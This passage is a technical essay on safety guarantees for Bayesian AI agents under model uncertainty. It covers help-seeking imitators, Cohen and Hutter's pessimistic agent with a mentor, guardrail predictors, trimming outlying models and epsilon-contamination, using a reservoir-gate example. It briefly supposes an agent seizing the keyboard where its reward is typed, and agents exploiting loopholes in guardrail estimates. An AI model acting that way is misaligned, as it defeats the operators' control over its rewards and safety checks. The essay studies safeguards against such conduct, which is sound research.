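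Suppose there are two actions and two models in the set. One model gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.5 and 0.5. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2. When it asks, the demonstrator's choice becomes new evidence about the models.

Unlike the reservoir agent, the imitator has a demonstrator to ask, which gives it a way to deal with contrived models. A model that matches the demonstrator until some event and then predicts bizarre behaviour will disagree with the other models when the event happens. That disagreement makes the imitator more likely to ask, and the demonstrator's answer is evidence against the contrived model.

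The theorems assume that the demonstrator's true policy is among the models. As before, it stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is now its prior weight. While it does, the imitator's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's, and events that would have been extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, though the bound on their probability tightens only slowly. The probability of asking also tends to zero. If there are A possible actions, the expected sum of the cubes of the query probabilities over all time is at most

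A × α^−3 × (24/w + 12).

Because α must be smaller than w, this bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether the bound can be improved.

One example of the imitator is a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each client, each of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, has a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 3^12, or about half a million, possible demonstrators. A client quits if the choices start to look clearly different from what they want. Over 20 runs with α = 10^−14, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Only about three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, and the imitator asked for help on about 4% of those.

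At step 1,000 of one run, the best-supported model assigned a probability of about 0.22 to one combination of features for the second client. Other models in the set assigned it probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities would be about 2 × 10^50 for these settings. The imitator asked far less often than this worst-case bound allows, but the toy problem's models have such a simple structure that the result is weak evidence of how the imitator would perform on other problems.

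### Choosing α without knowing the truth

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) briefly surveys agents that use Bayesian inference to decide when to seek help, and notes two tricky requirements. The prior must contain the true model or something close to it, and the agent must be able to compute or approximate the posterior. The relative cut adds another difficulty, because the designer must choose α relative to the true model's prior weight without knowing which model is true.

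If the designer overestimates the true model's prior weight, the calculated limit on the risk of ever losing that model will be too low. Suppose the designer thinks the weight is 0.05 and sets α = 0.0004. The calculated chance of losing the model is then at most 0.8%, but if the weight is actually 0.0005, the bound is 80%. Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on estimating this weight.

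The designer could instead average the risk over the models, weighting each by its prior probability. If the prior gives each model the right probability, the overall chance of ever dropping the true model is at most the sum, over all models, of the smaller of α and the model's prior weight. For twenty models and α = 0.0004, that is at most 0.8%. But this bound relies on the prior being right, and the average may be low even when a model with a very low weight has no protection at all.

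Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator act for the first N steps and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This helps if many wrong models make different predictions early on. If half the models assign high probability to one action and half to another, a single step can nearly double the true model's weight. It helps much less if the wrong models make almost the same predictions as the true one and the evidence against each appears at a different time.

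If the prior is based on description length, the weights also depend on the language used to describe the models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI system that explains the world rather than acting in it, favours theories with shorter descriptions because they are simpler. But a theory with a short description in one language may have a long one in another. If changing the language makes the true model's description ten bits longer, its prior weight falls by a factor of about 1,000, and α has to fall by the same factor to keep the guarantee. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda note that there are no clear criteria for choosing the language.

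The set is also hard to compute. An agent that averages over models can estimate the answer from a sample, but an agent that uses the relative cut has to rank the models and add up the weights of the heaviest. It then has to search the set for the model that predicts the most harm from each proposed action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to do much of this computation in advance, and ask how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in the networks' estimates. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that such estimates can approach the true posterior as computing power grows, even without more data. More computing power would then reduce calculation errors but leave B in the true posterior.

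### Two designs from 2026 that average instead

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, do without a set of plausible models. Their agent averages over all its models, but its prior allows for a large negative reward, −L, even though real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has, by its own estimate, little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. If the value it expects falls below a fixed level, it hands control to a trusted mentor. It also follows mentors at random times, less and less often, to learn from them.

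The reservoir example shows how this can replace a veto. With the objecting model's weight at 0.001, the averaging agent would keep the gate shut if the possible loss were more than 9,990 instead of 1,000. The designer now chooses L rather than α, and a larger L makes the agent more cautious. In Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on how far the agent falls short of its best mentor, the true model's prior weight w appears only as ln(1/w), so underestimating w weakens this bound much less than it weakens the imitator's. They still assume that w is greater than zero. Their safety theorem shows that only a mentor, never the agent's own optimizing policy, can be the first to trigger an event with a sufficiently simple description.

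LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, has also developed a guardrail that relies on an average. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that approximates the Bayesian posterior and predicts how likely its own answers are to cause harm. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with staying silent. The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, so an increase from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 counts about the same as one from 1% to 9%. LawZero expects the system to also monitor other AI systems and block their harmful actions.

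The 2026 paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that dangerously underestimates harm, given assumptions about how rare such predictors are and how little training favours them. This is a different danger from the one at the reservoir, because the theorem measures safety against the posterior rather than the true state of the world. The paper's theorems leave open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. If the spillway is cracked and only a model with a weight of 0.001 includes the crack, a predictor that matches the posterior exactly will still put the chance of disaster at about one in a thousand.

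## Does removing outlying models discard the warnings that matter most?

The likelihood-ratio, mass and relative cuts trim by evidence, removing a model because it has too little support, whatever it predicts about the proposed action. A designer could instead trim by verdict, removing the models with the most extreme forecasts, as some sports discard the highest and lowest judges' scores. Trimming by verdict has different drawbacks from trimming by evidence.

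### Dropping the worst forecasts

For each model, let g be the action's gain, which is its expected utility minus the default's. Sort the models from the lowest gain to the highest, so that g₁ is the worst forecast and w₁ is the weight of the model that makes it. A trimmed minimum ignores the worst forecasts up to a total weight of τ and uses the next one:

trimmed minimum = the first gᵢ for which w₁ + … + wᵢ > τ.

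A simpler version drops a fixed number of models, k, and uses gₖ₊₁. At the reservoir, either dropping one model or setting τ to 0.001 gives +10, and the gate opens.

A gentler option is to average over the worst fraction of models instead of discarding them. Starting from the lowest gain, the agent takes models until their weights add up to τ and computes

(w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ + r × gₘ₊₁) / τ,

where the first m models fit entirely within τ and r is the part of τ left over for the next one. In finance, the same average taken over outcomes instead of models is called expected shortfall. With τ = 0.01, opening the gate scores (−1 + 0.09)/0.01, or −91. The score becomes positive only when τ is above 0.101. At that point the objector makes up 0.001/0.101 of the average, or about 0.0099, which is the break-even weight for the gate. Lowering τ multiplies the influence of the worst models by 1/τ, until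 only the very worst one counts. Setting τ to 1 gives the ordinary posterior average.

The two rules differ most when the objector's forecast gets worse.

| Score for opening the gate | Objector predicts −1,000 | Objector predicts −1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain minimum | −1,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Trimmed minimum, τ = 0.01 | +10 | +10 |
| Average over the worst 20% | +4.95 | −4,990 |
| Average over all models | +8.99 | −990 |

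The trimmed minimum does not depend on how bad the discarded forecast is. If the designer trims by number of models, it also does not depend on how well the evidence supports that forecast. Suppose the model with the worst forecast had a weight of 0.5 and the other nineteen shared the rest. Dropping that forecast would still let the agent act.

Trimming by verdict can also drop a different model for each action. Suppose there are twenty gates and twenty equally weighted models, one of which is true. Each model predicts −1,000 from a different gate and +10 from all the others. If the agent drops the worst forecast for each gate, it approves all twenty, and opening them all is certain to cause the −1,000 outcome. If it instead removes one model based on the evidence, it approves only the gate for which that model predicted −1,000. If it averages the models, it approves none, because the average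 forecast for each gate is −40.5.

### The pessimistic agent and its mentor

Trimming by evidence has a less obvious drawback for a design that depends on contrived models. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an agent that chooses its world-models with the mass cut, set at β, and then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. A policy's value under a model is the total reward the model predicts, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

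Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At each step the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their posterior weights. It then computes X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world, and Y, the best worst-case value it can get by acting itself. The mentor chooses the next action if Y is 0 or if X exceeds Y by more than a random positive amount, so the agent is more likely to defer when the mentor's apparent advantage is larger.

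The main safety theorem concerns an event E, which can be any condition on the history and the next action, such as the first opening of a gate. Let μ be the true environment and w(μ) its prior weight. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time on its own. Over the agent's whole lifetime, either E never happens or the mentor chooses the action that first causes it. The theorem assumes that the true environment belongs to a class of all models computable within certain limits on time and memory, and that a program can check for E quickly enough to stay within them. But nobody has to describe E to the agent or know in advance that E is dangerous.

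The proof uses a contrived environment, μ_E, that matches the true environment μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The number c_E is the prior weight of μ_E divided by w(μ), the prior weight of μ. The ratio of their posterior weights stays at c_E until E happens.

Ville's inequality, which protects the true model under the relative cut, therefore protects the twin too. The twin's weight can fall to 1 − β only if the weight of μ falls to (1 − β)/(c_E × w(μ)) of its starting value, which happens with probability at most equal to that fraction.

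While the twin's weight is above 1 − β, the mass cut must keep it, because all the other models together weigh less than β. Any policy that would cause E at the next step then has a worst-case value of 0, since the twin predicts no reward from that point on. The agent prefers any policy with a worst case above 0, and if there is none, Y is 0 and the mentor chooses. Either way, the agent does not cause E itself.

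So the model that stops the agent is false, and a designer who removed every contrived model would also remove the guarantee.

### How little trimming the guarantee allows

Suppose w(μ) = 0.1 and c_E = 0.001, which gives the twin a prior weight of 0.0001. To keep the failure probability at or below 1%, the designer needs

1 − β ≤ 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000001.

The agent can therefore trim at most a millionth of the posterior weight. If it only had to keep the true model in the set, with the same confidence, it could trim a thousandth. With β = 0.99, the theorem's bound on the failure probability is 100, which guarantees nothing. Once the true environment has more than 99% of the weight, this agent keeps only that model and drops the twin.

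The agent's beliefs are correct by then, but it can still need the twin. It will avoid E if E lowers its reward, but if E raises its reward, the agent may cause it, even if E does harm that the rewards don't measure. Cohen and Hutter give an informal example, much like the recording system that an agent might tamper with, in which an operator types the agent's reward on a keyboard. The agent has less reason to seize the keyboard while its set includes a model in which the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are.

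The designer could raise w(μ) by letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start, but this would not change c_E, because the twin would gain weight at the same rate. In the example, even if the agent were certain about everything except the twins, it could trim only about one part in 100,000. If the prior halves with every extra bit of description, c_E also halves with every extra bit needed to specify E. A given β therefore protects only against sufficiently simple events, but it protects against all of them at once, because their twins' weights all change in proportion to the true environment's.

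The theorem applies equally to harmless and harmful events, so an agent that has never opened a gate will probably leave the first opening to the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, despite this caution, with probability 1 the value of the agent's policy becomes at least as high as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of asking for help tends to zero. This requires the agent's models of the mentor to include the mentor's actual policy, and true rewards to stay above some positive minimum. The result doesn't bound how long this takes. No finite performance bound is known for environments this general, and a regret bound is impossible because they can contain traps that an agent can't escape. The agent is also impractical to run unless its class of models is very simple.

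They hope the agent would outperform a human mentor by exploiting patterns that people miss. As a rough guide, they suggest, with some hesitation, that humans very often overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real. But the worked example needs β = 0.999999, and people presumably overlook far fewer patterns with that level of certainty.

Another of their examples shows that a cautious agent can still behave unlike its mentor. The mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. For every β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. An observer comparing a fair coin with a slightly biased one will eventually be 99% sure that the choices are biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. If the safety theorem covers this event, the agent will rarely cause it, so one of the mentor's tosses must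 usually raise the observer's confidence past 99%. The designer therefore has to trust the mentor even in situations that the mentor would not have reached alone.

### Small risks and flawed arguments

Models with little weight can also matter because all the heavy ones might be wrong for the same reason. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a safety report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

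P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also describe a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, which put the risk of a disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers noticed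 a flaw in the analysis. It used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but anyone able to do the analysis must be on a planet that has survived. The corrected calculation gave an even lower risk.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the nineteen favourable reservoir models share a flaw, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do. The chance of disaster is then 0.001, equal to the outlying model's weight. If the figures were 5% and 20%, it would be 0.01, and even an averaging agent would keep the gate shut. Removing the outlying model amounts to setting this chance to zero.

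This is a strong argument against trimming, but it doesn't support a veto, because Ord and colleagues still multiply each loss by its probability. They rely on this weighting to answer the objection that their method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They say that where no plausible mechanism links an action to disaster, not acting seems just as likely to cause one, so the expected losses cancel. This works for an agent that averages over models, but not for one that needs them all to agree. If one model predicts disaster from dropping the pencil, the agent can't drop it, even if another model predicts disaster from holding on to it.

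Extreme models matter even more if losses have no fixed limit. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that uncertainty about a model's basic parameters makes extreme outcomes more probable than the model alone suggests, even after Bayesian learning. Suppose, for example, that a river's yearly peaks follow a normal distribution. If an engineer knows the mean and standard deviation, the chance of a peak more than five standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. If she has to estimate both from ten years of readings, the chance of a peak more than five estimated standard errors above the estimated mean is about 1 in 2,700.

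How much of the expected loss trimming leaves out depends on how fast losses grow as events become less likely. Suppose each step up in flood size is ten times less likely but does twenty times as much damage. Each step then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, so ignoring the least likely floods leaves out the largest part of the loss. This can't happen in the pessimistic agent's design, because values always lie between 0 and 1.

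### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers would accept losing these warnings. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. One of his reasons is Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward later. However little you believe him, he can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet maximizes your expected utility. Someone who always maximizes expected utility would therefore hand it over and probably get nothing back.

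A unanimity agent is even more exposed to threats of this kind, because the threatened loss doesn't have to be large enough to offset its low probability. The argument for ignoring improbable threats is weaker when their probabilities aren't tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. It dismisses the mugging objection for AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

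A probability threshold is also hard to define. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 up to some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but each payoff is improbable enough to ignore, so a simple threshold discards them all. Pruss wants to keep the rule in an amended form.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that the result depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose the spillway has ten sections, and each section has one model, with weight 0.001, in which a crack there causes the disaster. The total probability of disaster is 0.01, enough to make opening the gate a loss on average. But dropping every model with a weight below 0.002 removes all ten, and the gate opens. If the designer had described them as one model of a cracked spillway,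 it would have been kept. A trimmed minimum with τ = 0.002 avoids this problem because it adds up the weights of all models that predict the loss before deciding what to drop.

Another of Barrington's objections still applies to trimming by verdict. An agent that ignores a possibility acts the same whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and whether it would destroy a fence or a town. Averaging over the worst fraction of models takes both the probability and the damage into account.

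Another approach is to use more than probability to decide which risks to ignore. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith uses normic risk, which depends roughly on how abnormal the circumstances would have to be for the harm to occur. This might separate a model with a cracked spillway, which is an ordinary fault, from a contrived model in which the laws of nature change when the gate opens. But some real failures look abnormal until someone understands them. Ord and colleagues describe a 1954 nuclear test that released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model.

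### The hot-model dispute

Climate scientists have had to decide whether to remove outlying models. CMIP6, a set of dozens of climate models, includes some that run much hotter than earlier ones. In 18% of the CMIP6 models, doubling carbon dioxide eventually causes more than 5°C of warming. Studies found that these hot models tended to reproduce historical temperatures poorly, and that those tested had trouble simulating the last ice age. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, therefore adjusted its global projections to fit other evidence. Depending on the scenario, this reduced the projected warming in 2100 by 0.2°C to 0.7°C compared with a simple average of the models.

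In *Climate simulations* (2022), Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues urged other researchers to make similar corrections. Their method uses the transient climate response, which is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year. They keep models with a response between 1.4°C and 2.2°C, which removes about 40% of the collection. These limits came from independent evidence, and the screen removes unusually cool models as well as hot ones, so it differs from trimming by verdict even though it selects models by how much warming they predict.

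The researchers who proposed screening the models didn't want to discard the hot ones altogether. Their article explaining the proposal, Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), put the chance that a doubling of CO2 would eventually cause more than 5°C of warming at above 5%. They suggested using the screened set to study likely outcomes and the hot models to study unlikely but severe ones.

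Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) thought that even this went too far, and responded with a letter to *Nature*, *Climate impact assessments should not discount ‘hot’ models*. A later study, which the World Meteorological Organization describes in *Impact studies should include high-sensitivity climate models* (2024), argues that the amount of global warming a model predicts is not always a good guide to how well it predicts regional changes. Screening models by global warming alone can therefore remove some that are useful for local questions.

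More recent evidence also counts against models at the cool end. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2025) compared the models with satellite measurements of energy entering and leaving the Earth from 2001 to 2023. Models with low sensitivity, especially those with less than 2.5°C of eventual warming per doubling of CO2, failed to reproduce the trends in reflected sunlight and outgoing heat.

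Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) estimate a transient response between 1.9°C and 2.6°C in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They argue that natural variability had temporarily slowed surface warming, so earlier estimates based on temperature trends were too low. A model with a transient response of 2.4°C fails the 2022 screen but falls within their range. If they are right, the screen removed some models that now look plausible, even though its limits were based on several kinds of evidence.

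Climate scientists could retest the hot models because they had kept them. An agent can also retest the models it has dropped if it keeps re-ranking them, except where a hazard produces no evidence until the agent acts.

A designer could also apply the suggestion to use different sets for different questions, giving the agent a trimmed set for reversible actions and the full set for actions that could do permanent damage. This would keep the rare warnings where a mistake would do the most harm. But if opening the reservoir gate could break the dam, the agent would have to use the full set, and the outlying model that disagrees would still keep the gate shut.

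## What does it achieve to cap the weight of arbitrary models?

Removing a dissenting model from the set discards its warning, but keeping it lets that one model block an action. Epsilon-contamination avoids this choice by keeping every conceivable model but limiting their combined weight.

### One trusted model and a small share for the rest

The designer picks a trusted model, P₀, and a number ε between 0 and 1. The plausible set then contains every mixture

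(1 − ε) × P₀ + ε × Q,

where Q, the contaminating model, can be any model in some stated class. If the class has no restrictions, the set contains exactly those distributions that give every outcome at least 1 − ε times its trusted probability. With a finite number of outcomes, as *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) explains, the agent only has to check the mixtures in which Q is certain of a single outcome. All the others are averages of these.

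*Choice deferral and ambiguity aversion* (Kopylov, 2009) traces the structure to work by Hodges and Lehmann in 1952. Peter Huber applied it to Bayesian priors in 1973. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) describes ε as how much error the statistician thinks the trusted prior could contain.

Let g be an action's expected gain over the default under P₀, and let L be the largest loss that any model could predict. The gain under a mixture is the weighted average of the gains under its two parts, so the lowest gain in the set is

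(1 − ε) × g − ε × L.

This is positive, and the agent acts, when

g > ε/(1 − ε) × L, or equivalently ε < g/(g + L).

In the reservoir example, if the trusted model is the average of the nineteen models that favour opening the gate, then g is 10 and L is 1,000, so the gate opens only if ε is below 10/1010, or 1/101. An agent that averages the models breaks even when the objector has this same weight. The α-maxmin rule, which mixes an action's best and worst values, also gives the same threshold here. If the trusted model is instead the posterior average of all twenty models, g is 8.99 and the limit on ε falls slightly, to 0.0089.

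The cap removes an arbitrary model's veto because the model enters the set only as part of a mixture, with a weight of at most ε. A thousand contrived twins that predict disaster must share the same ε, so adding them changes nothing unless one predicts a loss greater than L. The drawback is that the agent gives the worst model the full ε even when the evidence supports a much smaller weight. With ε = 0.02, the agent still doesn't act, although the model blocking the action has a posterior weight of only 0.001.

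If the default is risky, L has to be larger, because an arbitrary model can predict the worst outcome for the action and the best one for the default, and L is the difference in value between the two. Now suppose the agent uses the worst-case rule instead, and every action, including the default, could lead to the same worst outcome. Contamination then moves all the actions' scores towards that outcome's value by the same proportion, so the agent ranks the actions as P₀ does for any ε below 1.

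Economists have used epsilon-contamination in models of asset prices, job search and insurance, and Asano's *Portfolio Inertia and ε-Contaminations* connects it to investors who leave their portfolios alone. The acceptance condition may explain why they do. Suppose an asset could be worth anything from 0 to 200, its trusted average is 100, and ε is 0.05. The investor buys only below 95, sells short only above 105, and does nothing in between.

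### Losses without a limit

The designer has to choose L as well as ε. If the worst loss at the reservoir were 1,000,000, ε would have to be below about 1/100,000. If losses had no limit, the gate would stay shut for any ε above zero, so the cap would not weaken the veto at all. *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) avoids this by considering only actions with finitely many possible outcomes, so there is always a worst one.

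A designer who is unsure how bad things could get therefore still faces the problem of contrived models, because some contrived model will always predict the full loss L. Setting L too high stops the agent from acting, while setting it too low understates the danger.

How small ε must be also depends on whether the agent tests single steps or whole plans. A plan might open the gate ten times for a gain of 10 each time, while a broken dam would mean a total loss of 1,000 however often the gate had opened. The whole plan then has a trusted gain of 100 and passes if ε is below 1/11. Tested on its own, the first opening passes only if ε is below 1/101.

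### What evidence does to the cap

So far ε has stayed fixed, but Bayes' rule changes it. Let k be the probability of the evidence under Q divided by its probability under P₀. After the update, Q's share of the mixture is

εk / (1 − ε + εk).

A twin that predicts exactly what P₀ predicts has k = 1 and keeps its share. A share of 0.01 falls to about 0.0001 if Q predicted the evidence 100 times worse than P₀, and rises to about 0.50 if Q predicted it 100 times better. When P₀ considered the evidence very unlikely, some Q could have predicted it much better, so surprising evidence tends to increase the contamination.

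A small surprise can change the agent's decision. With ε = 0.005, the gate opens before any evidence arrives, but it shuts if a model that predicts disaster predicted the evidence just twice as well as P₀.

In a rich class, such a model nearly always exists. Suppose P₀ treats a coin as fair. The overfitted model that defeats the likelihood-ratio cut was certain of the exact sequence of 100 tosses that occurred, so its k is 2^100. Its share rises to almost 1, and the trusted model stays in the mixture with almost no weight.

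Limiting the contamination to twins of trusted models helps, but the twins' shares can still grow. Suppose P₀ is an average of twenty models that all favour opening the gate, each with a prior weight of 0.05. If the evidence eventually singles out one of them, that model and its twin will have predicted the evidence about 20 times as well as the average did. The gate then opens only if the original ε was below about 1/2000. In general, a twin's k is at most 1 divided by the prior weight of the model it copies.

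Alternatively, the designer could update P₀ alone and mix in arbitrary models again with weight ε before each decision. This fits Nishimura and Ozaki's description of a person who fears, with probability ε, that she is completely wrong and will remain ignorant in the future. The weight of the arbitrary models then stays at ε, however much the agent observes. An agent with ε = 0.02 would keep the gate shut forever, even after years of watching someone else open it safely.

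### When any result makes the agent less certain

Evidence that has nothing to do with the decision can still weaken the trusted model. Suppose ε is 0.005, P₀ assigns disaster a probability of zero, and someone flips a fair coin beside the reservoir. Before the flip, the highest probability of disaster in the set is 0.005, so the agent would open the gate.

The coin lands heads. One contaminating model was certain of heads and is also certain that opening the gate causes a disaster. It gave heads twice the probability that P₀ did, so its share rises to 0.00995. This is just above the break-even point of 0.0099, so the gate stays shut. Tails would have had the same effect, because the set also contains a model that was certain of tails. After ten flips, whatever the results, the highest probability of disaster is about 0.84.

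Statisticians call this dilation: the range of probabilities for an event gets wider whichever result the agent observes. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. Under P₀, the reservoir agent would do better not to watch the coin. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in certain robust Bayesian models, dilation appears in the long run as well as in small samples.

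The coin affects the decision only because the set includes models that link it to the dam. If every contaminating model had to treat the coin as fair and unrelated to the gate, k would stay at 1 and the flip would change nothing. But the designer would have to know in advance which observations are irrelevant. Committing to a plan before the flip also works in this case. "Open the gate whatever the coin shows" then has a lowest expected gain of 4.95, so it passes the test. But an agent that sticks to the plan after the flip is no longer applying the test to its updated set.

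### What narrower classes gain

Statisticians have mostly dealt with extreme contamination by restricting its shape. Besides arbitrary contamination, Berger and Berliner consider contaminating priors that are symmetric with a single peak, and priors that leave the whole mixture with a single peak. Either restriction rules out a contaminating prior that puts all its weight on one disastrous possibility far from the peak.

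Suppose the result of opening the gate can be any number from −1,000 to +10, and P₀ is concentrated at +10. If the mixture must have its only peak at +10, no bad result can be more likely than a milder one. Under the worst contaminating model, all results in the range are then equally likely, and their average is −495 instead of −1,000. The agent can now open the gate with ε up to 2/101, twice the earlier limit. But the assumption is doubtful for a dam, because dams tend either to hold or to fail, and a total failure could plausibly be more likely than a moderate leak.

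The same restriction has a larger effect on posterior probabilities. In this version of the problem, contamination affects only the prior for some unknown quantity, while everyone agrees on how probable the data are for each value of that quantity. For a hypothesis H, let p be its posterior probability under the trusted prior, and let m be the probability that the trusted prior gave the data. Let s₁ be the highest probability that any value consistent with H gives the data, and s₀ the highest for any value that contradicts H. If the contaminating prior is arbitrary, the posterior probability of H ranges from

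(1 − ε)mp / [(1 − ε)m + εs₀] to [(1 − ε)mp + εs₁] / [(1 − ε)m + εs₁].

The lower limit comes from a contaminating prior that puts all its weight on the value outside H that best fits the data, and the upper limit comes from one that puts all its weight on the best-fitting value inside H.

Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors with Unimodality*, credits Huber with first studying these ranges and works through an example with single-peaked priors. The unknown quantity has a normal trusted prior with mean 0 and variance 2. One measurement, with normal error of variance 1, gives an interval that contains the quantity with 95% posterior probability. The table shows how far that probability can move from 95% when ε is 0.1.

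| Measurement | Any contamination | Single peak at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.55 to 0.97 | 0.79 to 0.97 |

A measurement of 3 is more surprising under the trusted prior than a measurement of 1, and it widens both ranges. With arbitrary contamination, the probability of an interval meant to be 95% certain may be little more than 50%. Requiring the contamination to have a single peak recovers more than half of that loss.

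The right-hand column differs from Sivaganesan's published figures, which are 0.945 to 0.951 for the first measurement and 0.861 to 0.963 for the second. His printed formula divides the trusted prior's contribution by ε but not the contamination's, so it understates the contamination's influence. A direct check confirms that the published range for the second measurement is too narrow. Raising 0.9 times the trusted prior to a constant height from 2.48 to about 4.97 gives a prior that still has a single peak at 0, and under it the interval's posterior probability is only 0.79.

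Berger and Berliner also study a method in which the statistician picks the one prior in the class under which the data were most probable and uses only that prior, without considering a worst case. This may give good estimates, but it is a poor safeguard for an agent like the one at the reservoir, because a prior that includes a hazard fits no better than one without it until the hazard shows up in the data.

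### Where a value of ε could come from

Nishimura and Ozaki derive the rule from axioms about preferences. They start with five standard conditions and add two that mention ε. One is that an action can be no better than a lottery that gives its best outcome with probability 1 − ε and its worst with probability ε. The other says roughly that once a share ε of the worst outcome is set aside, the rest of the person's preferences follow the usual rules of expected utility. Together, the conditions hold exactly when she ranks actions by

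(1 − ε) × expected utility + ε × utility of the worst outcome.

With ε = 0 this is ordinary expected utility. The axioms already include ε, so the theorem describes what a person with a given ε will do but can't determine which ε she should have.

Kopylov's axioms combine the rule with Bewley's. His decision-maker has a set of beliefs that she might hold later, and a current belief within that set. When she can postpone a choice, she commits to an option only if it is at least as good as the alternatives under every belief in the set. When she can't wait, she scores each option by adding (1 − ε) times its expected utility under her current belief to ε times its lowest expected utility over the set. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues' theory, which derives unanimity and maxmin from a single set, is the special case in which ε is 1.

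This suggests that whether a single model should have a veto depends on whether the agent can wait. If the reservoir agent can safely leave the gate shut until it learns more, it should require unanimity. If the water is rising and it has to decide now, it can use the mixture, taking the posterior average as its current belief, and would open the gate if ε were below 0.0089.

In Kopylov's theory, we can calculate ε from a person's choices, except in some special cases. Suppose that when she has to choose immediately, she would give up a lottery with a winning chance of at most 0.35 for a bet on a flood, and at most 0.45 for a bet against one. These chances add up to 0.80, which is 0.20 short of 1. When she can wait, the chances are 0.20 and 0.30, which add up to 0.50 and so are 0.50 short. Her ε is then 0.20/0.50, or 0.4, and her current probability of a flood is 0.45.

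A number obtained this way measures her aversion to uncertainty, and Kopylov distinguishes it from the statisticians' ε, which measures possible error in the prior. It would also be a strange value to use for the reservoir agent. Kopylov reports that people in an early experiment by Becker and Brownson gave the least favourable probabilities an average weight of 0.768, though later experiments had mixed results. With that much weight on the worst outcome, the agent would open the gate only if the possible loss were about 3 or less.

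For safety, a track record seems a better basis for choosing ε. In ordinary robust statistics, ε can be the fraction of bad readings in a dataset, which people can estimate from similar datasets. Here, it would be how often models like P₀ have turned out to be badly wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg cited an estimate that closer scrutiny would lead journals to retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers, which gives a rough idea of the scale. The gate opens comfortably at 0.1% but narrowly stays shut at 1%.

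In their formula for flawed arguments, epsilon-contamination in effect sets the chance of catastrophe given a flaw to 1. If only one flaw in ten would lead to catastrophe, a designer who sets ε equal to the rate of flaws is about ten times too cautious.

### Warnings that deserve more than ε

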